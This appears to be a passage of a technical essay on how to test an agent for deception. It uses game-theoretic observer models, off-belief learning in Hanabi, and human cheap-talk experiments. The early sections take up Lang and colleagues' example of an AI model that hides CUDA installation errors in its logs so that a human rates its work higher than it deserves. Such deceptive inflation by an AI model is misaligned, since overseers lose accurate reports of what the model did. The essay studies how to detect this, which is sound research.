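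The best policy may mislead people even when there is no tie. Lang and colleagues describe a choice among four actions, two of which look the same to the person. The more valuable of the two often goes wrong, so the other is the best choice. That action looks better than it is, because the person thinks it might have been the more valuable one. This policy can't show deceptive inflation when it is measured against itself. A tester who wants to detect deception rather than poor performance could keep the fixed table and use a truthful policy as the reference, if the acts have accepted meanings.

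### If the person knows the policy

In an appendix, Lang and colleagues replace the fixed table with a person who knows exactly which policy the assistant follows, understands the environment and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. They prove that the apparent value then equals the true value for every policy:

J_obs(π) = J(π)

The proof uses the same average-belief calculation, applied to whole sequences of events. Even a person who saw nothing could rate the policy correctly by working out how well it does on average.

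Therefore, no policy can show deceptive inflation relative to the best policy, π*. Deceptive inflation requires J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). For this person, that would require J(π) > J(π*), which is impossible because no policy has a higher true value than π*.

The result doesn't mean that the person is never misled. Take the assistant that stops one time in three and otherwise tries CUDA with hidden errors. If the person knows this policy and CUDA installs half the time, p_hide is correctly 1/2. The averages are:

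- True value: 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3 = 7/3.
- Apparent value: 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 4.5 = 7/3.
- Average overestimation: 2/3 × 1.5 = 1.
- Average underestimation: 1/3 × 3 = 1.

The person's estimate is still 3 too high whenever a failure is hidden. It is 3 too low whenever the assistant stops, because the person thinks the silent log might hide a failure. The test no longer detects the hidden failures because the policy's apparent value, 7/3, is lower than the best policy's 3.5.

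Using the truthful policy as the reference doesn't restore the result if the observer's beliefs are still refitted to each policy. If a buyer knows each seller's policy, the half-honest seller and the truthful seller both have an apparent value of 1/2. The half-honest seller has a higher overestimation error but not a higher apparent value, so he doesn't meet the second condition. The definition can detect deceptive inflation in these cases only because it holds the observer's beliefs fixed.

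### Small mistakes in the table

A tester will rarely know the observer's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes in B do limited harm when a learning system uses the table to infer what the person values. If the system's version of the table is within a small distance ρ of the correct one, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

Here G is the true set of values, G̃ is the set the system infers, and the double bars denote size. Q is a number that depends on the correct table and the structure of the task. Halving the bound on the mistakes in the table therefore halves the bound on the mistakes in the inferred values.

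The theorem requires that the person's choices, interpreted with the correct table, determine G up to an added constant. The NumPy task meets this condition and the CUDA task doesn't. Q can also be very large if the choices barely reveal some of the values.

A simplified version of the NumPy task shows how this can happen. Suppose the system knows that stopping after Python is worth 1 and must infer the value of a successful quiet installation, which is really 6. If p_default is 0.5, the person values a silent log at 3.5. A system that wrongly uses 0.49 infers a value of (3.5 − 0.51) / 0.49, or about 6.1. If p_default is 0.05, the person values a silent log at 1.25, and a system that wrongly uses 0.04 infers (1.25 − 0.96) / 0.04 = 7.25. The mistake in the table is 0.01 both times, but the resulting error in the inferred value is more than ten times as large in the second case.

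The theorem concerns the values that a system infers, but a yes-or-no test for deception can still change its result after a tiny change in the table. In the CUDA task with an even chance of success, hiding errors has an apparent value of about 3.51 if p_hide is 0.83 and 3.48 if it is 0.84, while normal logging has an apparent value of 3.5. Hiding errors therefore counts as deceptive inflation at 0.83 but not at 0.84, although a hidden failure leads the person to overestimate the result by about 1 in both cases. A tester can show when a result is borderline by reporting the apparent values and the overestimation errors alongside the verdict.

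## Holding the observer at literal meaning or at a base policy

An observer's present beliefs are hard to measure, may be missing for messages that are never sent, and depend partly on the sender's reputation. A tester can avoid these problems by setting the observer's interpretation of messages independently of the sender's behaviour. The simplest rule is that the observer takes every message at its accepted meaning. A more general rule is that the observer interprets every past act as if a chosen *base policy* had produced it.

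### An observer who believes every word

Sobel calls an observer *credulous* if the observer always takes messages at their accepted meaning. Suppose a message means that the state is one of those in a set A. The credulous observer rules out every other state and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest:

P(θ | m) = P(θ) / P(A) if θ is in A, and 0 otherwise

Here P(A) is the total prior probability of the states in A. If a machine is sound with probability 1/2, worn with probability 1/4 and broken with probability 1/4, a credulous buyer who hears "it isn't broken" assigns probability 2/3 to sound and 1/3 to worn.

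A lie therefore leaves a credulous observer with a probability of 0 on the true state, the whole truth leaves a probability of 1, and a true but vague statement leaves a probability in between. In the two-state machine example, the seller's lie about a faulty machine now moves the buyer's belief that it is sound from 0 to 1, instead of to 2/3. A true report of "sound" produces a belief of 1 whoever makes it, so the test again flags only the lies.

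The truthful policy always makes a credulous observer certain of the truth, so the test flags any message that is less than the whole truth. The tester can apply it by comparing the seller's words with the machine, and hardly needs to think about beliefs. A tester who wants to allow some confidentiality can also separate lies from vague statements, because only lies make the observer assign probability 0 to the true state.

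However, the test may then flag people who mislead nobody. If every reader of references discounts "excellent" to "good", a referee who writes "excellent" of a good candidate informs them correctly, but a reader who took the word literally would overrate the candidate. Irony raises the same problem, because an ironic remark is usually a lie under Sobel's definition.

The test also misses inferences that real listeners draw. When Mary answers John's question about Valentino by saying that Valentino has been ill, a credulous listener learns only that fact. The test flags her for saying less than "yes", but it would flag a refusal to answer in the same way.

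Credulity also makes lies more harmful. Sobel proves that every lie to a credulous observer is damaging, provided that each lie changes what the observer would do. In the earlier example with a price of 50, the buyer who expected half-lies didn't buy if a sound machine was worth only 70. A credulous buyer who hears "sound" expects a value of 70, buys, and loses 50 if the machine is faulty.

### New messages that the observer can understand

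Joseph Farrell's *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993) proposed a more cautious use of accepted meaning. His players share a language, so an observer can understand even a message that no sender uses in equilibrium, which Farrell called a *neologism*. The observer should believe a neologism if it is credible, meaning that the senders who would gain from being believed are exactly those for whom it is true. An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no credible neologism would disrupt it.

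In the example of the engineer and the treasurer, a report of "large" leads the treasurer to spend 6.5 million. Suppose the engineer instead says that the project needs more than 6.33 million. A treasurer who believed this would spend about 8.17 million, halfway between 6.33 and 10. An engineer whose true figure is 6.33 wants 7.33 million, which is equally far from 6.5 and 8.17. Engineers with higher figures would gain from the new message and those with lower figures would not, so the message is credible.

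Farrell's rule therefore supplies a belief that Bayes' rule could not. It also makes "large" deceptive by Sobel's definition for any project that needs more than 6.33 million, much as a believable "tiny" made "small" deceptive. But the engineers who could send the new message also want to send it, so the old equilibrium breaks down. The survey *Aggregative Approach to Cheap Talk Credibilty* reports Farrell's finding that no equilibrium is neologism-proof in models with this kind of preference and equally likely states. In such a model, a tester who requires the reference policy to pass Farrell's criterion would find none that does.

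The rule doesn't help with admissions. A seller who wants only to make a sale gains nothing if the buyer believes that his machine is faulty, so "faulty" is not a credible neologism, even though most buyers would believe it at once. The engineer's unused word "tiny" is not credible under the rule either, because no engineer would gain by sending it. *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap‐talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018) found that the credibility of a new message helped to predict when senders would abandon an equilibrium, but in those cases the sender had something to gain.

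*Meaningful Talk*, by Streb and Gustavo Torrens, excludes the inverted code by building accepted meaning into the definition of equilibrium. A message can convey information only through its literal meaning, and an observer who doesn't trust the message can disregard it.

### Audiences that are partly credulous

Real audiences may include both trusting and suspicious people. Sobel notes that a "reasonable" observer could be credulous, fully rational or a mixture of the two, and that what counts as deception depends on which of these we assume.

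Suppose a quarter of buyers are credulous and the rest expect half-lies. After "sound", their average belief that the machine is sound is

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.75

After "faulty", everyone's belief is 0. The seller's lie about a faulty machine therefore moves the average from 0 to 0.75.

No buyer holds the average belief, though. With a price of 50 and sound machines worth 70, someone who was 75% confident that the machine was sound would expect a value of 52.5 and buy. A tester who treated the audience as one average buyer would therefore predict that the lie costs every buyer 50, when only the credulous quarter actually buy. Running the test separately for each kind of buyer avoids this mistake.

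Senders also adjust to the mixture. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies a sender who wants the observer to overestimate the state, when lying directly lowers the sender's utility or some observers are credulous. Observers who aren't credulous can learn the exact state in equilibrium, but the sender exaggerates it and credulous observers overestimate it.

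A simple version shows how large the inflation can be. Suppose the engineer reports one figure to many treasurers, a fraction α of whom are credulous. He wants each of them to spend b more than the project needs. If he adds c to every figure and the other treasurers subtract c, the credulous ones spend c − b more than he wants and the others spend b less than he wants. With squared losses, he has no reason to change his report if these two errors balance:

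α(c − b) = (1 − α)b, so c = b/α

If b is 1 million, the engineer adds 1 million when every treasurer is credulous and 4 million when a quarter are. He exaggerates more to everyone when he can fool fewer people. Kartik points out that full revelation of this kind requires the state to have no upper limit, so that the sender always has room to exaggerate.

Suppose the project needs 5 million and the engineer reports 9 million. A credulous treasurer believes 9 million and would have believed 5 million if told the truth, so the test flags the report. Every other treasurer infers 5 million and would have inferred 1 million from a truthful report, so the test clears it. Averaged over all the treasurers, the error is 1 million with the exaggeration and would have been 3 million with the truth. A tester who looked only at the average would conclude that the engineer had informed people better than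 an honest engineer would, even though he misled a quarter of them by 4 million.

Ying Chen's 2011 model adds senders who always tell the truth. Kartik describes an earlier version in which some senders are honest, some observers are naive, and the strategic senders still exaggerate. The honest senders remove the problem of unreached messages by ensuring that every message occurs.

To see why, suppose that a fraction h of sellers are honest and the rest call every machine sound. Only an honest seller ever says "faulty", so a buyer who hears it is certain that the machine is faulty, however small h is. After "sound", the buyer's belief that the machine is sound is 1 / (2 − h). If one seller in a hundred is honest, this is about 0.503, so the buyer learns almost nothing from "sound". If half are honest, it is 2/3, the same as for a single half-honest seller. The tester still has to assume that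 a rare admission comes from honesty and not from a mistake.

### Levels of suspicion

*Level-k* models start from credulity and add a few steps of suspicion. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, restates a model that he published in 2003. At level 0, senders tell the truth and observers believe them. Players at higher levels respond to simpler players. If the sender gains whenever the observer is wrong, as in a war, the reasoning goes like this:

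- A level-1 sender expects to be believed, and so lies.
- A level-1 observer expects that lie, and believes the opposite.
- A level-2 sender expects the observer to believe the opposite, and so tells the truth.
- A level-2 observer expects the truth, and believes it.

The pattern then repeats, with odd-numbered senders lying and even-numbered ones telling the truth. Freud's two travellers were climbing the same ladder.

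Each step depends only on earlier steps, so the reasoning isn't circular. Blume's loop also starts from literal interpretation but continues until nothing changes, whereas level-k players stop after a fixed number of steps. The tester has to choose that number, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose a machine is faulty, and a seller who wants the buyer to be wrong says "sound":

| Buyer's level | Probability on the truth after the lie | Probability on the truth after the truthful word | Test's result for the lie |
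|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Flagged |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Cleared |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Flagged |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Cleared |

If a fraction q of buyers are at even levels, buyers assign the truth an average probability of 1 − q after the lie and q after the truthful word. The test flags the lie on average only if q is more than 1/2, so replacing 51% with 49% would change the result.

The result doesn't alternate for an ordinary seller, who wants buyers to think every machine is sound. A level-1 seller calls every machine "sound", and a level-1 buyer learns nothing from the word. If the buyer would take "faulty" as an admission, sellers at every higher level keep saying "sound" and buyers keep ignoring it. The lie raises the buyer's belief that a faulty machine is sound from 0 to 1 at level 0, and from 0 to 1/2 at every higher level.

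When the sender exaggerates a number, the observer's level changes the result in a third way. Crawford describes later models in which a level-1 sender adds b to the truth and a level-1 observer subtracts it, while players at level 2 add and subtract 2b. Suppose the engineer reports 4 million for a project that needs 3 million:

| Treasurer's level | Belief after the report of 4 | Belief after a truthful report of 3 | Test's result |
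|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | Flagged |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Cleared |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Cleared |

At level 2, both reports leave the treasurer's estimate too low, but the exaggerated one leaves it closer to the truth.

Crawford illustrates the original model with two war stories. Before landing in Normandy in 1944, the Allies faked preparations for an invasion at Calais, and the Germans believed them. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, General Kongming lights campfires on the road where he is waiting to ambush the fleeing Cao Cao. Cao Cao thinks the fires are a bluff and takes that road. If the truthful policy is the reference, the test flags the Allies when the observer is at an even level. It doesn't flag Kongming at any level, because he sent the signal the truthful policy would have sent.

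According to Crawford, estimates usually put few or no people at level 0 and most at levels 1 to 3. If so, the credulous observer is a better description of the people a level-1 liar expects to meet than of the people he actually meets. This supports using that observer to judge the liar's intent, since Sobel's definition of deception depends on how the sender expects to be understood. It gives less support for using that observer to measure the lie's effect.

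Crawford argues that a level-0 sender who talks at random would make a model of communication trivial, since the result is babbling. He therefore doesn't start from one, although random play is a common starting point for games without messages.

### Interpreting the past through a base policy

Random behaviour is, however, a useful starting point for the method for cooperative agents introduced in *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021). Agents that practise with copies of themselves often invent private codes, then fail with partners who don't know them. Off-belief learning prevents this by controlling what an agent may infer from its partner's past actions.

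Let τ be the full history of a game, including facts that some players can't see, and let τⁱ be the part that player i has seen. The player's belief is

B(τ | τⁱ) = P(τ | τⁱ, π₀)

where π₀ is the base policy. The player reasons by Bayes' rule as if π₀ had chosen every past act. For a single message, this is the formula for σ from the start, with the base policy in place of the policy that the observer really expects.

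The method then finds a new policy, π₁, that does best if π₀ produced all past acts and π₁ will produce all future ones. When a player following π₁ acts, its partner will again interpret the act as if it came from π₀. The training step works as follows:

1. The player chooses an act on the basis of what it has seen.
2. A belief model, trained on games played by π₀, draws a possible set of hidden facts that fits what the player has seen.
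3. The program applies the act in this imagined state and simulates the partner's reply under the current version of π₁.
4. The player learns from the rewards in the imagined state and from an estimate of what would follow.

The real game continues separately. Suppose a Hanabi partner habitually hints "red" whenever the newest card is safe to play. If π₀ gives hints at random, the imagined hands in step 2 don't reflect this habit, so the player gains nothing by learning it. Hu and colleagues note that giving ordinary learning agents the beliefs from step 2 as an extra input wouldn't be enough, because the agents would still develop conventions and those beliefs would lose their meaning.

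Hu and colleagues prove what happens if the base policy ignores private information, as a random policy does. The probabilities of past acts then appear in both the top and the bottom of Bayes' rule and cancel. What remains is the *grounded belief*:

B_G(τ | τⁱ) = P(τ) · ∏ P(oₜ | τ) / Σ P(τ′) · ∏ P(oₜ | τ′)

Here oₜ is what the player observed at time t, ∏ multiplies over all times so far, and the sum covers every possible history τ′. A player with this belief uses what it observed but infers nothing from a partner's choice to show it. According to their Theorem 4, off-belief learning then produces an optimal *grounded policy*, one that does as well as possible with such beliefs. This holds in the limit as the agent's own choices become less random.

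They also prove that, for a given base policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, the method has only one answer, unlike the search for the least misleading policy.

A small game shows the difference. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. Alice can signal with a light bulb at no cost, pay 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one costs them 10, while Bob can decline to guess for 0.5. Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs with each method:

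- Pairs trained by ordinary practice used the bulb. When the researchers mixed the pairs, about half the combinations scored 10 and half scored −10, because "on" meant "cat" to some agents and "dog" to others.
- Agents trained by off-belief learning removed the barrier and scored 5 with any partner.
- Agents trained to respond to a random partner ended the game at once, because a random Bob would waste whatever Alice showed him.

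The third group resembles level 1 in a level-k model. Its agents expected random behaviour in both the past and the future, while off-belief learning assumes random behaviour only in the past.

Level 1 of off-belief learning can serve as the base policy for level 2, level 2 for level 3, and so on. At level 2, a player begins to infer things from its partner's choices, such as that an apparently good move the partner avoided was probably not so good. The average Hanabi scores, out of 25, were:

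| Program | With itself | With separately trained copies | With a program that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Foerster's earlier method | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The earlier method used a different network design, so its scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the fall from 23.97 to 2.52 shows how much a program can depend on a private code. Level 1 loses about 3 points by not using one, and higher levels recover most of them.

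### Choosing a base policy for a deception test

Hu and colleagues designed off-belief learning for players who share a goal, and they leave games with conflicting goals to future work. Its implications for a deception test are therefore an inference. A tester needs only the rule for beliefs, not the training method. The tester chooses a base policy, uses it to interpret the messages of both the actual seller and the truthful seller, and compares the results.

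Applied to the machine example, different base policies give different results for the lie that a faulty machine is sound:

| Base policy | Belief in sound after "sound" | Belief in sound after "faulty" | Test's result for the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a word at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | Cleared |
| Truthful | 1 | 0 | Flagged |
| Half-honest, like the actual seller | 2/3 | 0 | Flagged |
| Inverted | 0 | 1 | Cleared |
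| Calls every machine "sound" | 1/2 | Undefined | None |

A test with a random base policy never flags a liar, because a random speaker's words carry no information. The random base policy works in Hanabi because the rules guarantee that hints are true. A card that a partner identifies as green is green, even if the partner chose the hint at random. No rule guarantees that a seller's words are true, so they are like Alice's light bulb. Opening the machine's casing would be like removing the barrier, since the buyer could then see any fault, whatever the seller's reasons for opening it. The test could therefore flag a seller who keeps the casing shut when the reference policy would open it.

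Words don't acquire a meaning at higher levels of the hierarchy either. If the observer ignores words at level 1, all words are equally useful to the sender. Off-belief learning gives equally useful acts equal probability, so level 2 starts from random words again. Crawford avoided this problem by starting with truthful senders.

A truthful base policy reproduces the credulous observer, at least for the two words "sound" and "faulty". It doesn't cover vaguer statements, because it never produces them. One remedy is a base policy that picks at random, with equal probability, among all the true statements about which states are possible. With three states, there are seven possible statements, from "it is sound" to "it is sound, worn or broken", and four of them are true in any given state. Each statement therefore has a probability of 1/4 in every state that it fits. By Bayes' rule, the observer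 rules out the states that don't fit and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, which is Sobel's definition of credulity.

A base policy makes explicit how the tester assumes observers interpret messages, so other people can repeat the test or object to it. The tester must still decide how observers ought to interpret messages. A base policy also keeps a sender's bad reputation from making his lies count as less deceptive. If buyers know that a seller calls every machine sound, then in a test that uses their current beliefs, his lies move their probability that a machine is sound only to 1/2. With a truthful base policy, each lie moves that probability from 0 to 1, whatever his reputation.

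### How much people infer beyond literal content

Researchers have also used Hanabi to measure how far real players depart from a literal observer. *The Convention Gap* (2026) introduced the measure, and *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) used it to compare people with agents trained by off-belief learning.

Each time a player plays a card, a program calculates the probability that the card will fail, using only the hints given so far and the cards in view. It ignores that the partner chose one hint over another. The *convention gap* is the average of these probabilities minus the share of cards that fail. In an example from Fukushima and Puphal, five cards have failure probabilities of 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%, and one card fails. The average prediction is 40% and the actual failure rate is 20%, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

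*The Convention Gap* proves that, over many games, the gap approaches zero if the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. The converse doesn't hold, because positive and negative gaps in different situations can cancel. A positive gap also doesn't prove that the players share a convention, since a partner who tends to point out playable cards would produce one too.

Fukushima and Puphal report these gaps:

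| Players | Convention gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 1.57 |
| Level 2 | 12.40 |
| Level 5 | 21.68 |
| People, first collection of games | 26.16 |
| People, second collection of games | 27.62 |

The small gap at level 1 is expected, since those agents are trained to interpret hints literally. At level 5, the literal calculation predicts that 24.1% of played cards will fail, but only about 2.4% do. Most of that gap comes from the agents' habit of playing a card as soon as their partner hints its colour. A colour hint doesn't reveal a card's number, so on a literal reading these plays should fail 41.1% of the time, but they fail only 0.8% of the time.

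People in the first collection scored 18.52 on average and level 5 scored 24.16, so the human gap isn't a sign of greater skill. People and level 5 interpret colour hints about equally well. The largest difference is in what Fukushima and Puphal call *indirect reference*, where a player hints about one card to tell the partner to play another. In 193 cases, a person played a card that no hint had touched, just after a colour hint about a different card. Under the literal calculation, these cards had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. Level 5 rarely makes such plays.

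Those figures describe experienced players of one game, from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so people who haven't learned the conventions may infer much less. *The Convention Gap* also reports a smaller gap, of 16.4 points, for people playing with AI partners.

For players like these, a test with a literal observer would miss one kind of deception. An agent could give a true hint about one card, knowing that its partner will wrongly infer that a second card is safe to play. The literal observer would draw no conclusion about the second card, but a partner trained in the community's conventions would probably play it and lose a life.

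Partners can also misread an agent that isn't trying to mislead them. When Fukushima and Puphal paired level 5 with level 1, the cards level 5 played just after a colour hint failed 13.3% of the time. Level 1's hints were all true, but level 5 interpreted them as if its partner shared its conventions. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 level 1 scored with a copy of itself.

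## Checking the assumed observer against real ones

A tester who wants to know how a message affected real people needs an observer model that correctly predicts their beliefs. The tester can check the model by asking those people what they believe.

### Asking observers what they believe

Suppose a tester shows buyers the machine seller's words and asks each buyer how likely the machine is to be sound. Different observer models predict different answers:

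| Buyer | After "sound" | After "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| Takes words literally | 1 | 0 |
| Has learned how the actual seller talks | 2/3 | 0 |
| Ignores the seller | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Believes the opposite of what the seller says | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the observer refitted to the actual seller. The buyers' own answers are their present beliefs, which may match none of the rows. Suppose the average answer after "sound" is 0.8. Every buyer might expect the seller to lie about a quarter of faulty machines, or 40% of buyers might expect no lies while the rest expect lies about half of them. The tester can distinguish these two cases only by looking at the individual answers.

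To give buyers a reason to answer honestly, the tester can pay them a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of their error. If a buyer's real belief is p and the buyer answers x, the expected penalty is proportional to

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is smallest when x equals p. Watching what buyers purchase is easier but reveals less. If the price is 50 and a sound machine is worth 90, everyone who thinks the probability that the machine is sound is above 5/9 buys, so purchases don't distinguish buyers who believe the seller completely from those who expect half-lies.

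Some messages are too rare for the tester to wait for. Economists handle this with the *strategy method*, in which participants say in advance what they would do after every possible message, and the experimenter carries out the answer for the message actually sent. The method also produces answers for messages that are never sent, but these deserve less confidence because they never affect what the participant earns.

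A language model can also be the observer, for instance when it negotiates with another model. Experiments on people don't show whether such a model takes claims literally or discounts them. To measure this, the tester can run many separate conversations, give the model the same background and one possible message in each, and ask for a probability. If the model keeps no memory between conversations, its answers about rare messages won't depend on earlier messages. The probability it states may differ from the one its decisions imply, so the tester should check both.

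### Receivers who discount too little

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's model on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 participants. In each round, a computer paired participants who had not met before and showed one of them, the sender, a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9). The sender sent a message such as "The number I received is 9", and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most when the action matched the secret number, and the sender earned most when the action exceeded it by an amount d. Both saw the number, the message and the action at the end of the round.

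The theory predicts that less information gets through as d rises. The table compares correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those in the experiment. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall exactly together, and a correlation of 0 means they have no such relation.

| d | Number and message: predicted, actual | Message and action: predicted, actual | Number and action: predicted, actual |
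|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

All three actual correlations fell as d rose, as predicted. But except when d was 0.5, senders revealed more than the equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than it predicts.

The clearest evidence comes from the 580 exchanges in which d was 4. The only equilibrium is then babbling, and receivers should choose 5 whatever they hear. Cai and Wang's figures allow a comparison of the receivers with a literal reader and with someone who knows how these senders use each message:

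| Message | Times sent | Literal reading | Average secret number behind it | Receivers' average action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 9 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Receivers used the messages but partly discounted them. After "9", a reader who knew the senders' habits would have estimated about 6, and receivers chose 6.6 on average, which is about four fifths of the justified discount. After "5", they made only about two fifths of it. The figures for "1" are the least certain because they come from only 31 cases, and an average of 31 cases is roughly three times as uncertain as an average of 332.

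Receivers earned 65.8 points a round, less than the 71.6 or so they could have expected from ignoring every message and choosing 5. Cai and Wang ran one session for 31 rounds with d fixed at 4 and found no clear sign that practice moved behaviour towards the equilibrium. To check whether receivers were just deferring to an expert, they also tried giving senders a signal that showed the right number nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. The pattern stayed much the same.

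These numbers show how far a verdict can depend on the observer. Take the average action as a rough measure of what receivers believed, and flag a message if it leaves the estimate further from the secret number than the truthful message would have. The results for four common exaggerations are:

| Secret number and message | Times sent | Literal reader | Actual receivers | Reader who knows the senders' habits |
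|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sent as 5 | 35 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| 3, sent as 7 | 25 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| 5, sent as 9 | 72 | Flagged | Flagged | Cleared |
| 7, sent as 9 | 83 | Flagged | Cleared | Cleared |

When the number was 7, saying "9" brought receivers closer to the right answer than the truth would have, since their guesses averaged 6.6 after "9" and 4.8 after "7". When the number was 5, saying "9" left them further off, at 1.6 too high, while the truth would have left them 0.7 too low. A reader who had learned the senders' habits would have been 1.0 too high after "9" and 1.8 too low after "5", so the exaggeration would have brought that reader closer than the truth. Some of these exaggerations were not plain lies, because senders could ask the computer to pick at random from several numbers, and receivers knew this.

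Later experiments have found similar behaviour. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of such experiments suggest that senders naively exaggerate by adding some amount to the truth. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, with secret numbers from 1 to 5, in which receivers again responded to messages more than was good for them. *Cheap Talk Games* repeated it with participants in Taiwan and found that senders again revealed more than the equilibrium predicts, but the same participants came closer to the equilibrium when there were only three possible numbers. The amount of discounting may therefore depend on how hard the task is, so a tester should measure it in the setting where the agent will act.

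### Senders who expect disbelief

People sometimes tell the truth to mislead. Sutter (2007), in *Deception through telling the truth?!*, measured how often this happens in a game with two options. One option always paid the receiver more, and the other always paid the sender more. Only the sender knew the payoffs. The sender told the receiver that one of the options would earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chose an option. Sutter also asked each sender which option they expected the receiver to choose.

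The 570 participants formed 285 pairs, divided among three sets of payoffs. In the first column, the sender's payoff in euros comes before the receiver's:

| Payoffs from A and from B | Senders who lied | Truthful, expecting belief | Truthful, expecting disbelief | Receivers who followed the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5, 6. B: 6, 5 | 44% | 31% | 25% | 67% |
| A: 5, 15. B: 6, 5 | 35% | 36% | 28% | 75% |
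| A: 5, 15. B: 15, 5 | 59% | 9% | 32% | 74% |

About 95% of the liars expected the receiver to believe them. Of the senders who told the truth when lying could gain them 10 euros, only 21% expected to be believed. Sutter proposed classifying senders as deceptive whenever they expected the receiver to choose B, which raises the share of deceptive senders by about 20 to 30 percentage points.

An honest person might also tell the truth while expecting not to be believed, because they refuse to lie. To find out how common this was, Sutter ran the game with another 342 people in teams of two or three and recorded the senders' discussions on video. Of the 52 teams that sent the true message, 37 expected the receivers to choose B. In 34 of those 37, members said that the truth would earn them more because the receivers would do the opposite. The other three wanted to avoid lying. Some teams noticed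 that the receivers might foresee this trick, and that the reasoning could go on forever, but all of these teams still sent the truth.

The videos show the motive only for teams, and teams behaved differently from individuals. Teams expected receivers to follow their message 44% of the time, compared with 70% for individuals. The two-option design also makes a double bluff unusually easy. Sutter notes that a third option might remove the reason for it, since a receiver who disbelieves one recommendation would still have to choose between the other two.

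Even if a tester measures the receivers' beliefs, the counterfactual test can't detect these double bluffs, because the sender uses the same words as the truthful policy. Sobel's definition can detect them, but to apply it the tester must also elicit the sender's expectations.

The senders' expectations were often wrong. Receivers followed the message 72% of the time overall, and they had no way to tell a true message from a false one. Therefore, most senders who told the truth hoping to be disbelieved probably led the receiver to the better option and so failed to deceive.

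Even the 72% figure fits more than one kind of observer. Perhaps 72% of receivers believed the message and 28% did the opposite. Or perhaps 44% believed it and 56% ignored it, with half of those happening to choose the recommended option. A double bluff could fool people only in the first case. The strategy method separates the two cases, because someone who ignores messages gives the same answer to both messages. Sutter reports that Hurkens and Kartik used it in a similar game and found that about a third of receivers ignored the message, which only one sender in 30 had expected.

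### Messages that start without a meaning

A retreat or a coloured tag may mean nothing to observers the first time they see it. Blume et al. (1998), in *Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Meaning of Messages in Sender-Receiver Games*, studied how people come to agree on a meaning. Participants played many times, and after each period they saw a summary of how other pairs had played. *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015), which builds on this method, says that small groups in Blume's experiments could develop conventions fairly quickly. Its own experiments found that meaning can emerge in a variety of settings. Blume, DeJong and colleagues, in *Evolution of communication with partial common interest*, extended the work to senders and receivers whose interests only partly agree, using some messages that started without a meaning and others that already had one.

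A tester who measures such an observer must therefore also record when the measurement was made. Suppose sellers start tying blue or green tags to their machines, and buyers don't know what the colours mean. A buyer first treats a machine with either tag as equally likely to be sound or faulty, as if he had already seen one sound and one faulty machine with each colour of tag. He then sees eight blue-tagged machines, all sound, and eight green-tagged ones, all faulty. He now believes the next machine has a 9/10 chance of being sound if its tag is blue and a 1/10 chance if its tag is green.

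A seller who ties a blue tag to a faulty machine on the first day doesn't affect the buyer's belief, because it would be 1/2 with a green tag too. Once the buyer has experience with the tags, the same act moves his belief from 1/10 to 9/10. A test that relied on beliefs measured on the first day would therefore miss every later misuse of the tags.

### Which wrong assumption costs more

Sometimes nobody has measured how people use their messages, and an observer has to guess. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which wrong guess is worse for a robot that learns what a person wants by watching them. A *literal* person just pursues the goal, while a *pedagogic* person acts to teach the robot what the goal is. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching.

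In their example, the robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but doesn't know whether they may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that grass is forbidden and sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot raises the probability to 2/3, and a pedagogic robot raises it to 1.

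The calculation is the same as for the machine seller. Forbidden grass corresponds to a sound machine, and walking on the pavement to the word "sound". The literal person uses the pavement as the half-honest seller uses that word, and the teacher uses it as the truthful seller does. The robot's average squared errors are therefore the same as the buyers' errors:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
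|---|---|---|
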